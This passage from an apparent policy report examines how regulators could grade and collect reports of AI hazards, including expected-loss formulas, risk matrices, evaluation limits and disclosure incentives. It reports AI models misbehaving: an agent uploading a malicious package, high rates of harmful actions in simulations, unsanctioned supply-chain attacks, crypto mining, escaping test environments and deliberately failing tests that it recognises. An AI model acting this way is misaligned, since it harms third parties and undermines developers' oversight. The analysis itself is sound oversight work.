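The severity scale was the weakest part. Grok users created about 6,700 images an hour at the peak, and OpenAI estimated that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Gomez and colleagues report that combining the individual cases let both incidents pass the severity test. But they also report that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Both scored level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for adding categories together, so neither should have passed under a strict application of the scale. The assessors seem to have reached the answer they thought right despite their own scale.

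A smaller doubt is whether the espionage case meets the immediate trigger. The paper reports that it does, but a cyberattack by human spies does not clearly fit any of the three conditions as the paper summarises them. A regulator would need a fuller definition before officials could apply the trigger quickly.

The ricin plot exposed a problem with the order of the criteria. The assessors discarded the case at the first step because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, so they never reached the trigger for weapons. Discarding the case may have been correct, since the accused already knew some toxicology. In a real emergency, however, investigators might need weeks to find out whether a chatbot had helped, and early warnings are most useful during those weeks.

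Some low-level harms continue across a large population without a clear beginning or end, so they never occur as a distinct incident. One paper calls these "standing conditions". If an assessor treated such a condition as a permanent reason to escalate, escalation would lose its meaning. The paper suggests copying banks, which accept a normal level of fraud and respond when losses exceed a set tolerance. An AI developer would do the same with a measured rate of harm.

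Latent misalignment is not a standing condition in their sense, because it has not yet harmed anyone, but the same approach could work. Developers could run a fixed exercise on every new model and notify a regulator when the rate of harmful actions exceeded, say, 10%. Mythos 5, at 80%, and the newer Claude models, at 30%, would both exceed that limit, and an official record would then show the difference between them.

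The ten cases are also a limited test. The framework's designers chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, with no independent set of correct answers, and they acknowledge that other assessors might decide some cases differently. None of the ten was a dangerous capability that a developer had found before release, and the designers treat escalation as a question for dangers that appear once a model is in use. The test therefore supports the near-miss criterion much better than it supports using the framework for laboratory findings.

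### Getting a level on the day of the discovery

The table applies each design to three of the 2026 discoveries. It assumes that the relevant developer was subject to the rules in question.

| Design | What it grades | Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking score | Claude Mythos 5's malicious package | Mythos 5's 80% rate of harmful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 framework | Application | No level for the score itself | No level for the event | No level for the rate itself |
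| Yellow and red lines | Model | Yes, under cyber offence | Only as evidence about the model | Possibly, under loss of control |
| Frontier safety policy | Model | Yes, on the developer's own scale | Only as evidence about the model | Only if the policy has a suitable threshold |
| SB 53 | Event | Not reportable | Probably not reportable | Not reportable |
| National security case | Event | Not an incident before release | An incident if the model was public and the case relied on containment | An incident on the same conditions |
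| Escalation framework | Event | No outcome, as nothing had happened | Alert, or escalate if it counts as loss of control | No outcome |

Of these designs, only a model threshold could grade a capability on the day of the test. An evaluator could have compared Moonshot's score with the threshold immediately, provided that somebody had already chosen the test and the score that would count. TC260's application levels would have come later, as companies built products on K3.1 Pro and each product acquired a purpose and a number of users. Nobody could have applied the escalation framework until somebody used the model in an attack or the model did something unexpected.

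A threshold for hacking ability would have revealed little when Anthropic found the PyPI upload, a near-miss, in its records in July 2026, because the company already knew that the model could hack. The escalation framework could have graded the upload that day, once the assessor had decided what "loss of developer control" means. The coding agent in the test set received only an alert although it had acted on its own, which suggests a narrow reading of the phrase. On that reading, the upload would also have been an alert. That grade is coarse, since it would cover both a package that 15 systems installed and one that nearly reached 15 million.

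The 80% rate is the hardest of the three to classify. It could count as an incident under Ortega's definition, but the definition would not give it a level. The Shanghai lines come closest to grading it because they cover loss of control, but an evaluator would have to decide how often a model must misbehave in a simulation before it crosses a line.

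## How would a risk grade be worked out, and how far can it be trusted?

China's vulnerability levels and warning colours already rate dangers in advance, but neither scale estimates the likely loss. To estimate that loss for an AI danger, a grader would need to know the worst credible harm, how likely it is, how soon it could happen, which safeguards remain and whether anyone could reverse the harm.

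### Turning a danger into a number

The worst credible harm is the largest loss that a grader can trace step by step from the danger. For a model that can hack, the path might start with a criminal opening an account and end with a hospital unable to read its patients' records. The grader should have to write the path down. Otherwise almost any capable model could get the top grade, because somebody can always imagine a catastrophe.

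Likelihood depends on how often people would attempt the attack and how much the model would help them. The simplest formula multiplies both by the loss:

expected loss per year = attempts per year × added chance of success × loss per success

Criminals also succeed without AI, so the formula counts only the chance that AI adds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller version. For each type of attack, it subtracts the expected harm without AI from the expected harm with AI, then adds up the differences.

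Here is an example in which every input is invented. A developer plans to offer an online model that can break into hospital networks. Criminals make 20 serious attempts on large hospitals each year, the model adds 2 percentage points to their chance of success, and each successful attack costs 500 million yuan:

20 × 0.02 × 500 million = 200 million yuan a year

The CAC's threshold for an especially major incident is a direct loss of 100 million yuan, so the model's hacking ability would rate as especially major on that scale.

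The short formula underestimates the added loss if the model also attracts new attackers. For example, if the model raises the number of attempts from 20 to 30 and the chance of success from 5% to 7%, the expected loss rises from 500 million yuan to 1.05 billion, an increase of 550 million.

Graders can estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing it into steps and multiplying the chances of each. Suppose an attacker has to enter a network, take over an important computer, spread to others and lock the files, with a 50% chance at each step once the previous one has worked. The whole attack would succeed 6.25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If an AI model raised the chance at two of the steps to 80%, the attack would succeed 16% of the time.

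By the same arithmetic, a model that is excellent at answering biology questions may add little to the danger of a biological attack. The attacker still has to obtain, prepare and spread the material, and if those steps nearly always fail, better information barely changes the total risk. Anterola and colleagues describe six such steps but think there is too little evidence to estimate the result.

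Safeguards reduce the number of people who can misuse a model. Anterola and colleagues represent this with an exposure factor, which is 1 when the public can use the model through the developer's online service and lower when only vetted customers can. It can be higher than 1 if the developer publishes the weights, because users can then retrain the model and remove its protections. If vetting cut exposure to a tenth in the hospital example, the expected loss would be 20 million yuan and the grade would fall to major. The developer should have to show that the vetting works, for example by measuring how often impostors pass the identity check.

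Officials should act faster when harm could come sooner, but they should not lower a grade because the harm is further off. Moonshot promised to release Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights within 12 days of announcing the model, which would have left a regulator little time to respond. An equally dangerous model with no release date would leave more time for testing.

A developer can shut down an online service but cannot recall published weights, so less doubt is acceptable when deciding whether to publish weights. When a risk estimate is uncertain, a grader could use the middle of its range to decide whether to open the service and the top to decide whether to publish the weights.

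### How far one input can move the grade

In the hospital example, the added chance of success is the hardest input to estimate. The table varies only that figure and keeps the 20 attempts and the 500 million yuan the same.

| Added chance of success | Expected loss per year (yuan) | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 million | Relatively major |
| 0.2% | 20 million | Major |
| 1% | 100 million | Especially major |
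| 2% | 200 million | Especially major |
| 10% | 1 billion | Especially major |

If the grader knows only that an attempt's chance of success is between 0.1% and 10%, the danger could be at any of the top three levels. If the other inputs are also uncertain, with 10 to 40 attempts a year and a loss of 250 million to 1 billion yuan per success, the expected annual loss could be anywhere from 2.5 million to 4 billion yuan, which covers all four levels.

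The official levels are narrow compared with this uncertainty. The relatively major level runs from 5 million yuan to just under 20 million, and the major level from 20 million to just under 100 million. An estimate with a tenfold range therefore spans at least two levels, unless the whole range is below 5 million or above 100 million.

Another problem is that the CAC's thresholds apply to losses from one incident, whereas the formula gives an average over a year in which there may be no attack. In the example, the model would cause an average of 0.4 extra successful attacks a year, with about a one in three chance of at least one. Each successful attack would cost 500 million yuan, which makes the expected annual loss 200 million. A model that helped with 40,000 small frauds a year costing 5,000 yuan each would have the same expected loss, although each fraud on its own would be a general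 incident. Anterola and colleagues have the same problem when they compare annual totals with the $1 billion threshold in California's SB 53, which applies to a single incident. They treat the threshold as a rough guide to size.

A regulator could still use the yuan thresholds, but would have to state that a risk level means expected loss per year. It would probably also need higher thresholds. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview could add about $67.9 billion a year to the harm from cybercrime worldwide. Even a thousandth of that is several times the threshold for an especially major incident. On the existing scale, most leading models would get the top level, so the grade would not distinguish between them. Thresholds that started at 100 million yuan and rose tenfold with each level would separate them better.

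Money is also a poor measure of some harms. For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues propose counting casualties, which avoids putting a price on a life. A Chinese grader could similarly count the people affected by attacks on water or medical services and compare that number with the CAC's thresholds for daily needs.

### What the published estimates are based on

The $67.9 billion figure depends on many assumptions. Anterola and colleagues start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their result is proportional to that estimate, so the interval alone would put the added harm anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion. They chose the other main inputs themselves, including how the baseline harm divides among types of attack and how much each form of release exposes the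 model to misuse, and they call these inputs illustrative.

About 73% of the total comes from attackers with modest skills, who use methods such as phishing and common malware. The model leaves out defenders' own use of AI against these attacks. The total would fall to $30.7 billion if better defences prevented three-quarters of this part of the harm, and to $18.25 billion if they prevented all of it.

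Anterola and colleagues therefore rely most on their result that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion a year in expected harm, which holds across the whole range for the cost of cybercrime. They are much less sure about limiting the model to vetted customers. Expected harm would stay below $1 billion only if the restrictions cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access, and nobody has shown that existing restrictions do this. This kind of estimate is good enough to show that a danger is far above a threshold, but not to reliably distinguish two neighbouring levels.

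Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tested how well experts can supply the inputs. They built risk models for nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage. They linked these quantities to an AI model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, so that a higher score would raise the risk estimate.

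For one of the nine, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited agreed to take part. For each input and level of AI ability, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and estimated again. Each expert made about 50 estimates per round, and a regulator could not repeat this process for every new finding.

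The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This is partly because quantities, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI became more capable, so these estimates were least certain for the most dangerous models.

The experts' stated confidence was an inconsistent guide to how far their estimates could be trusted. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range. The correlation between that distance and the width of the range averaged 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One participant's estimate for AI-assisted attacks was a third of the baseline figure without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

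To save time, Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. When the probabilities and quantities were multiplied together, the human estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's, which could change a grade by two levels. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

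Even so, the experiment gives some support for publishing estimates. If one expert calls a model "high risk" and another calls it "medium risk", they may not know why they disagree. If they write down their inputs, they may find that they agree about the chance of success and disagree only about how many criminals would try. A regulator could then look for evidence on that point, perhaps in police records.

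The benchmarks are also becoming outdated, and a mapping from score to risk is of little use once every new model gets nearly full marks. In Murray and colleagues' calculations, the best model of late 2025 solved 55% of the tasks on the Cybench benchmark. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues were excluding Cybench because models solved about 93% of them.

### Grading a tendency without a frequency

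The formula works best for a dangerous capability that people might misuse. Criminals already attack hospitals, so a grader can look up how often they try, how often they succeed and what the attacks cost. The grader then has to estimate how much the model changes these figures.

Latent misalignment has no such baseline. Claude Mythos 5's 80% rate of harmful actions comes from a simulated exercise, and nobody knows how often ordinary use puts a model in a similar position. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that customers give a model 10 million tasks a year. The 80% rate would imply 8,000 harmful actions a year if one task in a thousand resembles the exercise, but only eight if one in a million does. An expected loss based on either figure would mostly reflect the grader's guess about how common such tasks are.

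*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) says that scenarios in which humans lose control of an AI are unprecedented by definition, so early estimates must rely heavily on experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the method behind the nine cyberattack models. The method is meant to cover loss of control too, though most of the paper's examples come from cybersecurity. Experts could estimate the frequency of misalignment, but they would have no past cases of serious harm to check their estimates against.

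In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) propose a different approach for dangers that cannot be measured this way. Their Oxford memo, based on a meeting of experts from government, industry and research, recommends numerical estimates where possible and representative scenarios elsewhere. The top tier would be for a scenario that had fully come true, and lower tiers for one that had partly come true. For Mythos 5, the full scenario might be an AI agent that spreads malicious software to thousands of companies. The upload to PyPI, which reached 15 systems, would mean that this scenario had partly come true.

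A regulator could adapt this by giving each danger a level for the worst credible harm and a separate rating for the strength of the evidence. The table suggests how the evidence might affect the response when the worst case is severe.

| Evidence | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | One unexplained episode | More tests before a wider release |
| Moderate | The same behaviour in repeated simulations | Limits on which systems the model can reach |
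| Strong | Similar behaviour in simulations and on real systems | No use in sensitive settings until new tests show improvement |

The evidence for Mythos 5 would be strong because its upload was real and the later exercise showed that the behaviour could recur. For GPT-6 Astra, the worst case would be similar but the evidence would be moderate, because it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks only in simulations.

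The level and the strength of the evidence should stay separate in the grade. If weak evidence lowered the level, a developer could get a better grade by doing fewer tests. When the two are separate, the level of an untested model with access to a power grid would still reflect its severe worst case, and the weak evidence would be a reason to test it.

However, this method does not distinguish a one in ten chance of disaster from a one in ten thousand chance if the evidence for both is equally good. It also depends on what graders consider credible. They could require each step of the path to have happened before, in a test or in the real world, but this would exclude new kinds of disaster.

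### Grids that rank dangers backwards

Many organisations use a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity, instead of multiplying the two. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such grids can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

For example, a grid could divide likelihood at 50% and loss at 500 million yuan. A danger would be graded low if it is low on both scales, high if it is high on both, and medium otherwise.

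| Danger | Chance | Loss if it happens (yuan) | Grade from the grid | Expected loss (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 100 million | Medium | 65 million |
| B | 38% | 370 million | Low | about 141 million |

Danger B has more than twice the expected loss of danger A but gets the lower grade. A regulator who dealt with medium dangers first would wrongly start with A.

This is most likely to happen when severe dangers are also rare. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) describes the pattern that Cox used, in which likelihood falls steadily as severity rises. The two dangers in the table fit this pattern, because the chance falls by one percentage point for every extra 10 million yuan of loss. On that line, every medium danger has an expected loss below 125 million yuan and every low danger has an expected loss above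 it. The grid therefore does worse than random guessing, because it gets every comparison between the two grades wrong.

AI dangers probably follow a similar pattern, though less neatly. Chatbots often make small mistakes, but a model would rarely shut down a city's hospitals. Vatanpour and colleagues expect this pattern wherever people have worked to make the worst events less frequent.

Cox also found that a typical grid can clearly rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many pairs fall in the same box or in boxes whose possible values overlap. Two people can give the same risk opposite ratings because they decide for themselves what counts as "likely" or "severe".

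Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the rules Cox derived for a risk grid whose top grade always means a larger risk than its bottom grade. For example, a top-grade box cannot share an edge with a bottom-grade box, so the grid needs at least three grades. The top grade also cannot appear in the row for the lowest likelihood, because that row includes chances close to zero.

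Under this last rule, a very unlikely AI catastrophe could never get the top grade. A regulator could avoid this problem by setting a minimum probability for the lowest row, such as one in a thousand, because a large enough loss would still give a high expected loss at that probability.

Vatanpour and colleagues tested the criticism on real data about 12 infections that patients can catch from donated blood. The infections followed the pattern, with a correlation of −0.81 between frequency and severity. The grid still put the observed risks in the right order, and the researchers reproduced Cox's reversal only after generating four extra data points from a curve fitted to the real ones. But the infections that the grid graded low had calculated risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. They conclude that organisations can keep using grids to inform decisions, as long as the grid does not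 determine the decision.

Calculating the expected loss before assigning a level avoids the reversal if the inputs are right. But one level can still cover very different losses. Losses of 100 million and 100 billion yuan are both especially major, so a grade should include the estimated loss as well as the level. It should also give the estimate's range, because a single figure can look more exact than it is. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem with numerical risk scores in general in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. "Between 10 million and 1 billion yuan" is less convenient than "200 million", but it shows more accurately how much the grader knows.

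### When tests miss a danger

A capability test shows only the least that a model can do. Caputo and colleagues make this point about AI testing in general. For hacking, Anterola and colleagues report that performance on a 32-step simulated company network improved by up to 59%, with no sign of a limit, when testers raised the computing budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A developer could therefore get a lower risk grade by testing with fewer tokens, unless the regulator set the budget.

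The results of small tests also depend heavily on chance. GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network in 2 of 10 attempts. According to Anterola and colleagues, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in one evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one.

Outside testers who see only a model's answers may miss more risks than those with access to its internal workings or training data. Ziosi and colleagues cite research which found that tests limited to outputs detect too few risks. Developers have reasons to refuse deeper access, since it could expose trade secrets or make the model easier to steal.

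More runs reduce the effect of chance but cannot correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. If a model fails on purpose, a hundred failures may be no more informative than one. TC260's latest framework also describes this behaviour, so Chinese regulators already have a reason to question a low score.

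### Making an uncertain grade useful

A regulator with only 12 days, as in Moonshot's case, could not carry out a long expert study, but it could give a provisional grade. Caputo and colleagues recommend assigning a model to a preliminary tier even before training, based on its expected abilities, and checking the tier during training, after training and after release.

Developers have already classified some models provisionally. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having a "High" biological capability without definitive evidence. In May 2025, Anthropic provisionally declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. It kept the precaution for its April 2026 models. Acting on suspicion is sensible, but after a year it is hard to tell whether a provisional classification still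 reflects doubt or has become permanent by default.

An expiry date would force someone to reassess the grade. Caputo and colleagues do not propose one, but a regulator could easily add it, for example by grading a hacking capability for 90 days. The grade should not simply lapse then, because a developer would benefit from delaying the tests. The existing precautions could stay in force until an assessor issued a new grade.

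A regulator could also grade a danger at the top of its plausible range. The hospital model would then be graded especially major, because its expected loss could be as high as 1 billion yuan. The main advantage is that this gives the developer a reason to reduce the uncertainty. If a model fails all 10 runs of a hacking test, its true success rate could still be as high as 31%, by the same statistical method that gave GPT-5.5 a range of 3% to 56%. After about 370 failures in a row, the upper limit would fall below 1%. At the $168 median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest network, 370 runs would cost about $62,000, which is little for a leading developer. But this works only if the model performs as well as it can and the test resembles a real attack.

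Anterola and colleagues reverse the burden of proof in their minimum threshold for hacking. A developer would have to add safeguards once tests showed that the model's success rate was above zero, so in practice a single complete success would be enough. The number of runs and the computing budget would be fixed in advance. This threshold is harder to dispute than a grade based on what a model might be able to do, but if a model failed every run by chance, its developer would not have to add the safeguards.

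Using the top of the range could give too many models the highest grade, and officials might learn to ignore it, as people do with a permanent orange warning. Caputo and colleagues suggest a safety margin that depends on the measurement error and grows as the risk rises. A regulator could use a modest margin for an online service that the developer can shut down, and the full upper limit for a model whose weights have been published.

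Independent assessors would make it harder for a developer to choose convenient inputs. Hiring an outside company does not ensure independence if the developer selects the assessor, defines the task and can block publication. Ziosi and colleagues list proposed remedies, including pooled funding, a regulator's list of assessors who rotate between companies, and a legal right to publish critical findings. But few organisations have the skills and computers to test the most advanced models, so rotation may mean choosing among the same handful.

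Government agencies would need to supply some of the inputs too. A developer can measure how well its model hacks, but it has little idea how many criminal groups are likely to attack Chinese hospitals next year. Caputo and colleagues think governments are better placed to study malicious groups and should share what they know with developers. In China, the police and the CAC could provide figures from past incidents without naming the victims.

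A grader should revise the grade when the evidence changes. Caputo and colleagues give the examples of new malicious groups, new ways around a model's safeguards, and add-on tools that make an old model more capable. In the hospital example, a better study might narrow the estimate of the added chance of success from 0.1–10% to 0.5–2%. The expected loss would then be 50 million to 200 million yuan, and the grader could rule out the relatively major level.

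Reports that operators already file after harmful incidents would help with this. Reports of attacks on hospitals, for example, would show how often criminals use a particular model, whether they succeed and how much the damage costs. Anterola and colleagues expect that mandatory incident reports could greatly improve their estimates. The CAC's current measures would provide only part of this evidence, because they do not require reports of general incidents or failed attacks. A grader who saw only serious, successful attacks would know how much they cost but could not calculate how often attacks succeed.

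## Would developers report a danger that has hurt no one?

An operator cannot easily hide a six-hour outage because its customers notice, but a company that gets a worrying test result may never disclose it. A regulator who wants to grade AI dangers early therefore depends on developers to run tests and report what they find, even though the prospect of a grade gives them reasons not to test or report.

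### What a developer loses by reporting

A high grade could bring a short deadline, an inspection and an order to postpone a release. A developer that wanted to avoid these could test less, understate the result or keep it secret, and outsiders would struggle to tell. Even real break-ins can go unnoticed. Claude's intrusions into outside companies were discovered only because Anthropic searched its own records. A company that expected a penalty for each case might have searched less thoroughly.

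Fines alone are unlikely to change this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a high grade would delay a model and cost its developer 100 million yuan. If a concealed result has a 5% chance of being discovered, the fine for concealment would have to exceed 2 billion yuan (100 million ÷ 0.05) to make reporting cheaper than concealing. The actual maximum fine for a company that fails to protect its network is 10 million yuan. If outside checks raised the chance of discovery to 50%, a fine of just over 200 million would be enough. If a faster review also cut the cost of the delay to 10 million, just over 20 million would be enough.

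Developers have other motives. Some want to be honest, and others fear that an employee will reveal the danger. At least two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai, publicly assessed the hacking ability of their own models in 2026, and the ROME agent's developers described how it mined cryptocurrency. Two is few compared with the 17 Chinese companies that have pledged to assess their models before release, although others may have published evaluations that drew less attention.

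These disclosures are also weak evidence of how developers would behave under a grading system, because the results did not affect any grade. Developers can even use a high hacking score to advertise a model's skill with code. Moonshot might have written about K3.1 Pro differently if a score of 81% had meant suspending the release.

### Leniency for incidents, not for hazards

Article 11 of the CAC's measures, as translated by CBL Translations, allows officials to reduce or waive a company's penalty if it took appropriate steps to prevent, report and deal with the incident. They can do the same for the individuals responsible. The measures also encourage outside organisations and members of the public to report serious incidents, and the CAC runs a hotline, 12387, for reports.

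Someone who reports a hazard gets no such assurance, because Article 11 refers to incidents and Article 12 defines an incident by the harm it caused. An official might well be lenient with a developer who volunteers a bad test result, but the measures don't require it. The report could even be used as evidence against the company, since regulators can now fine an operator for lax security that harmed nobody. The Hangzhou retailer, for example, might incriminate itself by telling the CAC about its open database.

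The measures do not require operators to report a hazard. Article 10 brings heavier punishment for late, incomplete, false or misleading reports, but only if the operator had to make the report and significant harm resulted. If the hazard later causes an incident, the reporting deadline starts running when the operator learns of the incident. The closing report must cover causes and responsibility, so officials may discover, after the harm has occurred, that the operator had known about the hazard for months.

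The CAC could remove part of this imbalance by extending Article 11 to hazards. For example, it could promise not to fine a company on the basis of a prompt and truthful hazard report, while keeping the right to punish a company that caused the danger deliberately or ignored an order to fix it. The promise would also need to cover the employee who makes the report, who could otherwise lose their job even if the company avoided a fine.

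### Two days to tell the ministry

China already requires companies to report security flaws in their network products, even if no attacker has used them. A company that discovers a flaw must report it to the industry ministry within 48 hours. The industry ministry, the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security jointly issued the rules in July 2021. According to Duan and Xie, in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, the rules took effect on 1 September 2021, with the CAC as coordinator and the industry ministry as one of the supervisors.

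The rules also restrict what researchers can publish. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) explains that researchers may not release details of a flaw before a patch exists unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry. They also may not exaggerate a flaw's severity or publish code that demonstrates an attack.

The duty does not depend on a severity level, so companies don't have to argue about grades in the first two days. But Scott, Brackett and colleagues (2022), in *Dragon tails*, write that the rules don't make clear which companies and researchers they cover or how serious a flaw must be to need reporting. They suspect the vagueness may be deliberate, since it lets officials decide later whom to punish.

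A case from the rules' first months shows why this worries researchers. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, who worked on security at Alibaba Cloud, privately told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used free software tool. Apache maintains Log4j and was best placed to fix the flaw. A month later the industry ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months, apparently because the company had not told the ministry promptly. It is unclear whether the ministry relied on the new rules or on its contract with the company.

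Scott and colleagues consider Alibaba's handling of the Log4j flaw close to best practice. The penalty was mild, but it fell on the company that had found the danger. A company that had never examined Log4j would have had no reporting deadline to miss. An AI developer could likewise conclude that testing its models exposes it to the risk of a penalty.

To see whether the rules discouraged researchers from reporting flaws, Scott and colleagues examined public records from five technology companies, which often credit the people who report flaws. They checked for changes when the first draft was made public in July 2020, when the rules were published in July 2021 and when enforcement began that September. They found no significant change at Apple or VMware. Red Hat's credits to Chinese organisations had fallen sharply in 2017, long before the rules. F5 had credited no Chinese organisations.

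Microsoft's credits to Chinese organisations fell from 59 in June 2020 to 11 in July and stayed low. A statistical model based on earlier trends predicted about 549 credits over the following 20 months, but the actual number was 213, or 61% fewer. One company, Qihoo 360, accounted for nearly all of the drop. Scott and colleagues think the more likely cause was the trade restrictions that the US government placed on the company on 5 June 2020. Credits without a named organisation rose at the same time, so some researchers may have kept reporting without public acknowledgement.

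The study therefore offers little evidence that mandatory reporting stopped Chinese researchers from telling foreign companies about flaws. It cannot rule out a later effect, because the Microsoft figures cover only about six months of enforcement.

The Chinese database CNVD published a few hundred flaws a year in industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso think CNVD was probably waiting for patches before publishing, and suspect that manufacturers were not receiving the reports they needed to write them. One foreign manufacturer told them that it submitted its own flaws to the ministry but did not receive other people's findings about its products in return. This is a single account, but it shows how compulsory reporting could give officials more information while the people who could fix the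 problem get less.

### Where the reports go

The 2021 rules are officially defensive. The Strategist's *China’s vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* notes that they emphasize preventing malicious activity against Chinese networks, including fraud and extortion. The databases can serve that purpose, because security companies that see a flaw early can detect attacks that use it before a patch is ready. Cary and Del Rosso acknowledge this advantage but could not confirm that the companies have early access.

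They worry most that the same reports help Chinese intelligence agencies attack other countries. The ministry must pass reports to the police and to the national computer emergency response centre, which runs CNVD. CNVD's partners with access to the reports include the Beijing office of a Ministry of State Security bureau and a company that has worked for the military. An unpatched flaw is valuable to a hacker, and because of the 48-hour deadline, the government usually learns of a flaw before a patch exists.

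Cary and Del Rosso describe how intelligence agencies can obtain the reports, but they do not follow any particular report from the ministry to an attack. They cite Microsoft's assessment that the rules "likely" contributed to a rise in attacks by Chinese groups using previously unknown flaws. Other governments also have an interest in keeping flaws secret. American officials review the most severe flaws that their agencies find and decide case by case whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw for their own operations. The main difference is that China's rules require companies to report flaws, whereas American companies do so voluntarily.

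An AI developer would have similar reasons for caution. A full report on K3.1 Pro's hacking ability might include working attacks on the software in Moonshot's test. If the CAC collected such reports, it would need to limit who could read them and bar their use in offensive operations. Developers would still have no way to check that the agency followed these rules.

### How pilots report their mistakes

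Aviation regulators faced the same reluctance. On 1 December 1974, a TWA crew preparing to land near Washington misunderstood an instruction and flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

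The US Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the agency gave the job of collecting reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts may phone the sender for details. They then remove the names, return the identifying part of the form to the sender and put the anonymous account in a public database. They also alert the authorities to urgent hazards.

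The aviation agency also encourages reporting by normally waiving the fine or suspension for breaking a rule if the pilot files within ten days, the breach was inadvertent, and the pilot has not been found in violation during the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The Civil Aviation University of China runs a comparable voluntary system, so Chinese regulators could draw on a domestic example.

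Anonymity would be harder to achieve for AI because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft, but few companies train leading models. A report that an open-weight Chinese model had solved 81% of a set of hacking tasks would identify Moonshot at once. An AI channel would have to rely on confidentiality, so the recipient would know who sent a report but would not be allowed to tell anyone, including the people who impose fines. Separating the body that receives reports from the one that imposes fines, as NASA's system does, would still be useful. In China, a university or a technical institute could receive hazard reports and send the CAC only the findings that need action.

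A voluntary channel also cannot measure how common a danger is. If reports of agents escaping from test environments doubled, the escapes might have become more frequent, or engineers might have become more willing to admit them.

### When the report itself is dangerous

An account of a security flaw can help an attacker, whereas a pilot's account of a missed runway does not help anyone crash an aircraft. One case illustrates the security risk. Anthropic and OpenAI, each testing unreleased models, found weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that keep the internet secure. The companies said in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, so they had always existed. Nobody had reported any harm from them.

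The companies told the US government about the findings and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to them, tightened security around their most capable models, and decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They also began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

The companies gave the public mainly advice, urging organisations to adopt newer encryption that is designed to resist quantum computers. It uses different mathematics and does not share the weaknesses. The companies moved their own deadline for switching from several years away to the first half of 2027. An organisation can follow this advice without knowing how the attack works. But The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the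 statement names no algorithm, so outsiders cannot tell which systems are most exposed or check the assurance that there is no immediate threat to the public.

American agencies also described the danger differently on the same day. On 2 December the National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. Three agencies, including the NSA, said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both descriptions can be true if the danger is severe but not imminent. A grade with separate ratings for severity and timing would have made this clear without revealing the method.

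Secrecy also raises the question of whether companies should look for such weaknesses at all. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom the companies cite, argued that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The companies add that early findings give defenders time to act, and that people trust cryptography because it has survived repeated attempts to break it. These are good reasons to keep testing, though a spy could steal each new finding. A grading system that punished companies for finding weaknesses would leave more discoveries to people who do not intend to report them.

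A hazard report could have two parts. The first would give the grade, the kinds of system at risk, the strength of the evidence and the precautions to take, and officials could share it widely. The second would contain the prompts, code or mathematics needed to reproduce the finding, and only a few named specialists could read it. Some reports would be hard to divide this way, because a rival who learns only that an attack is possible would already know where to look.

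### Sharing findings among competitors

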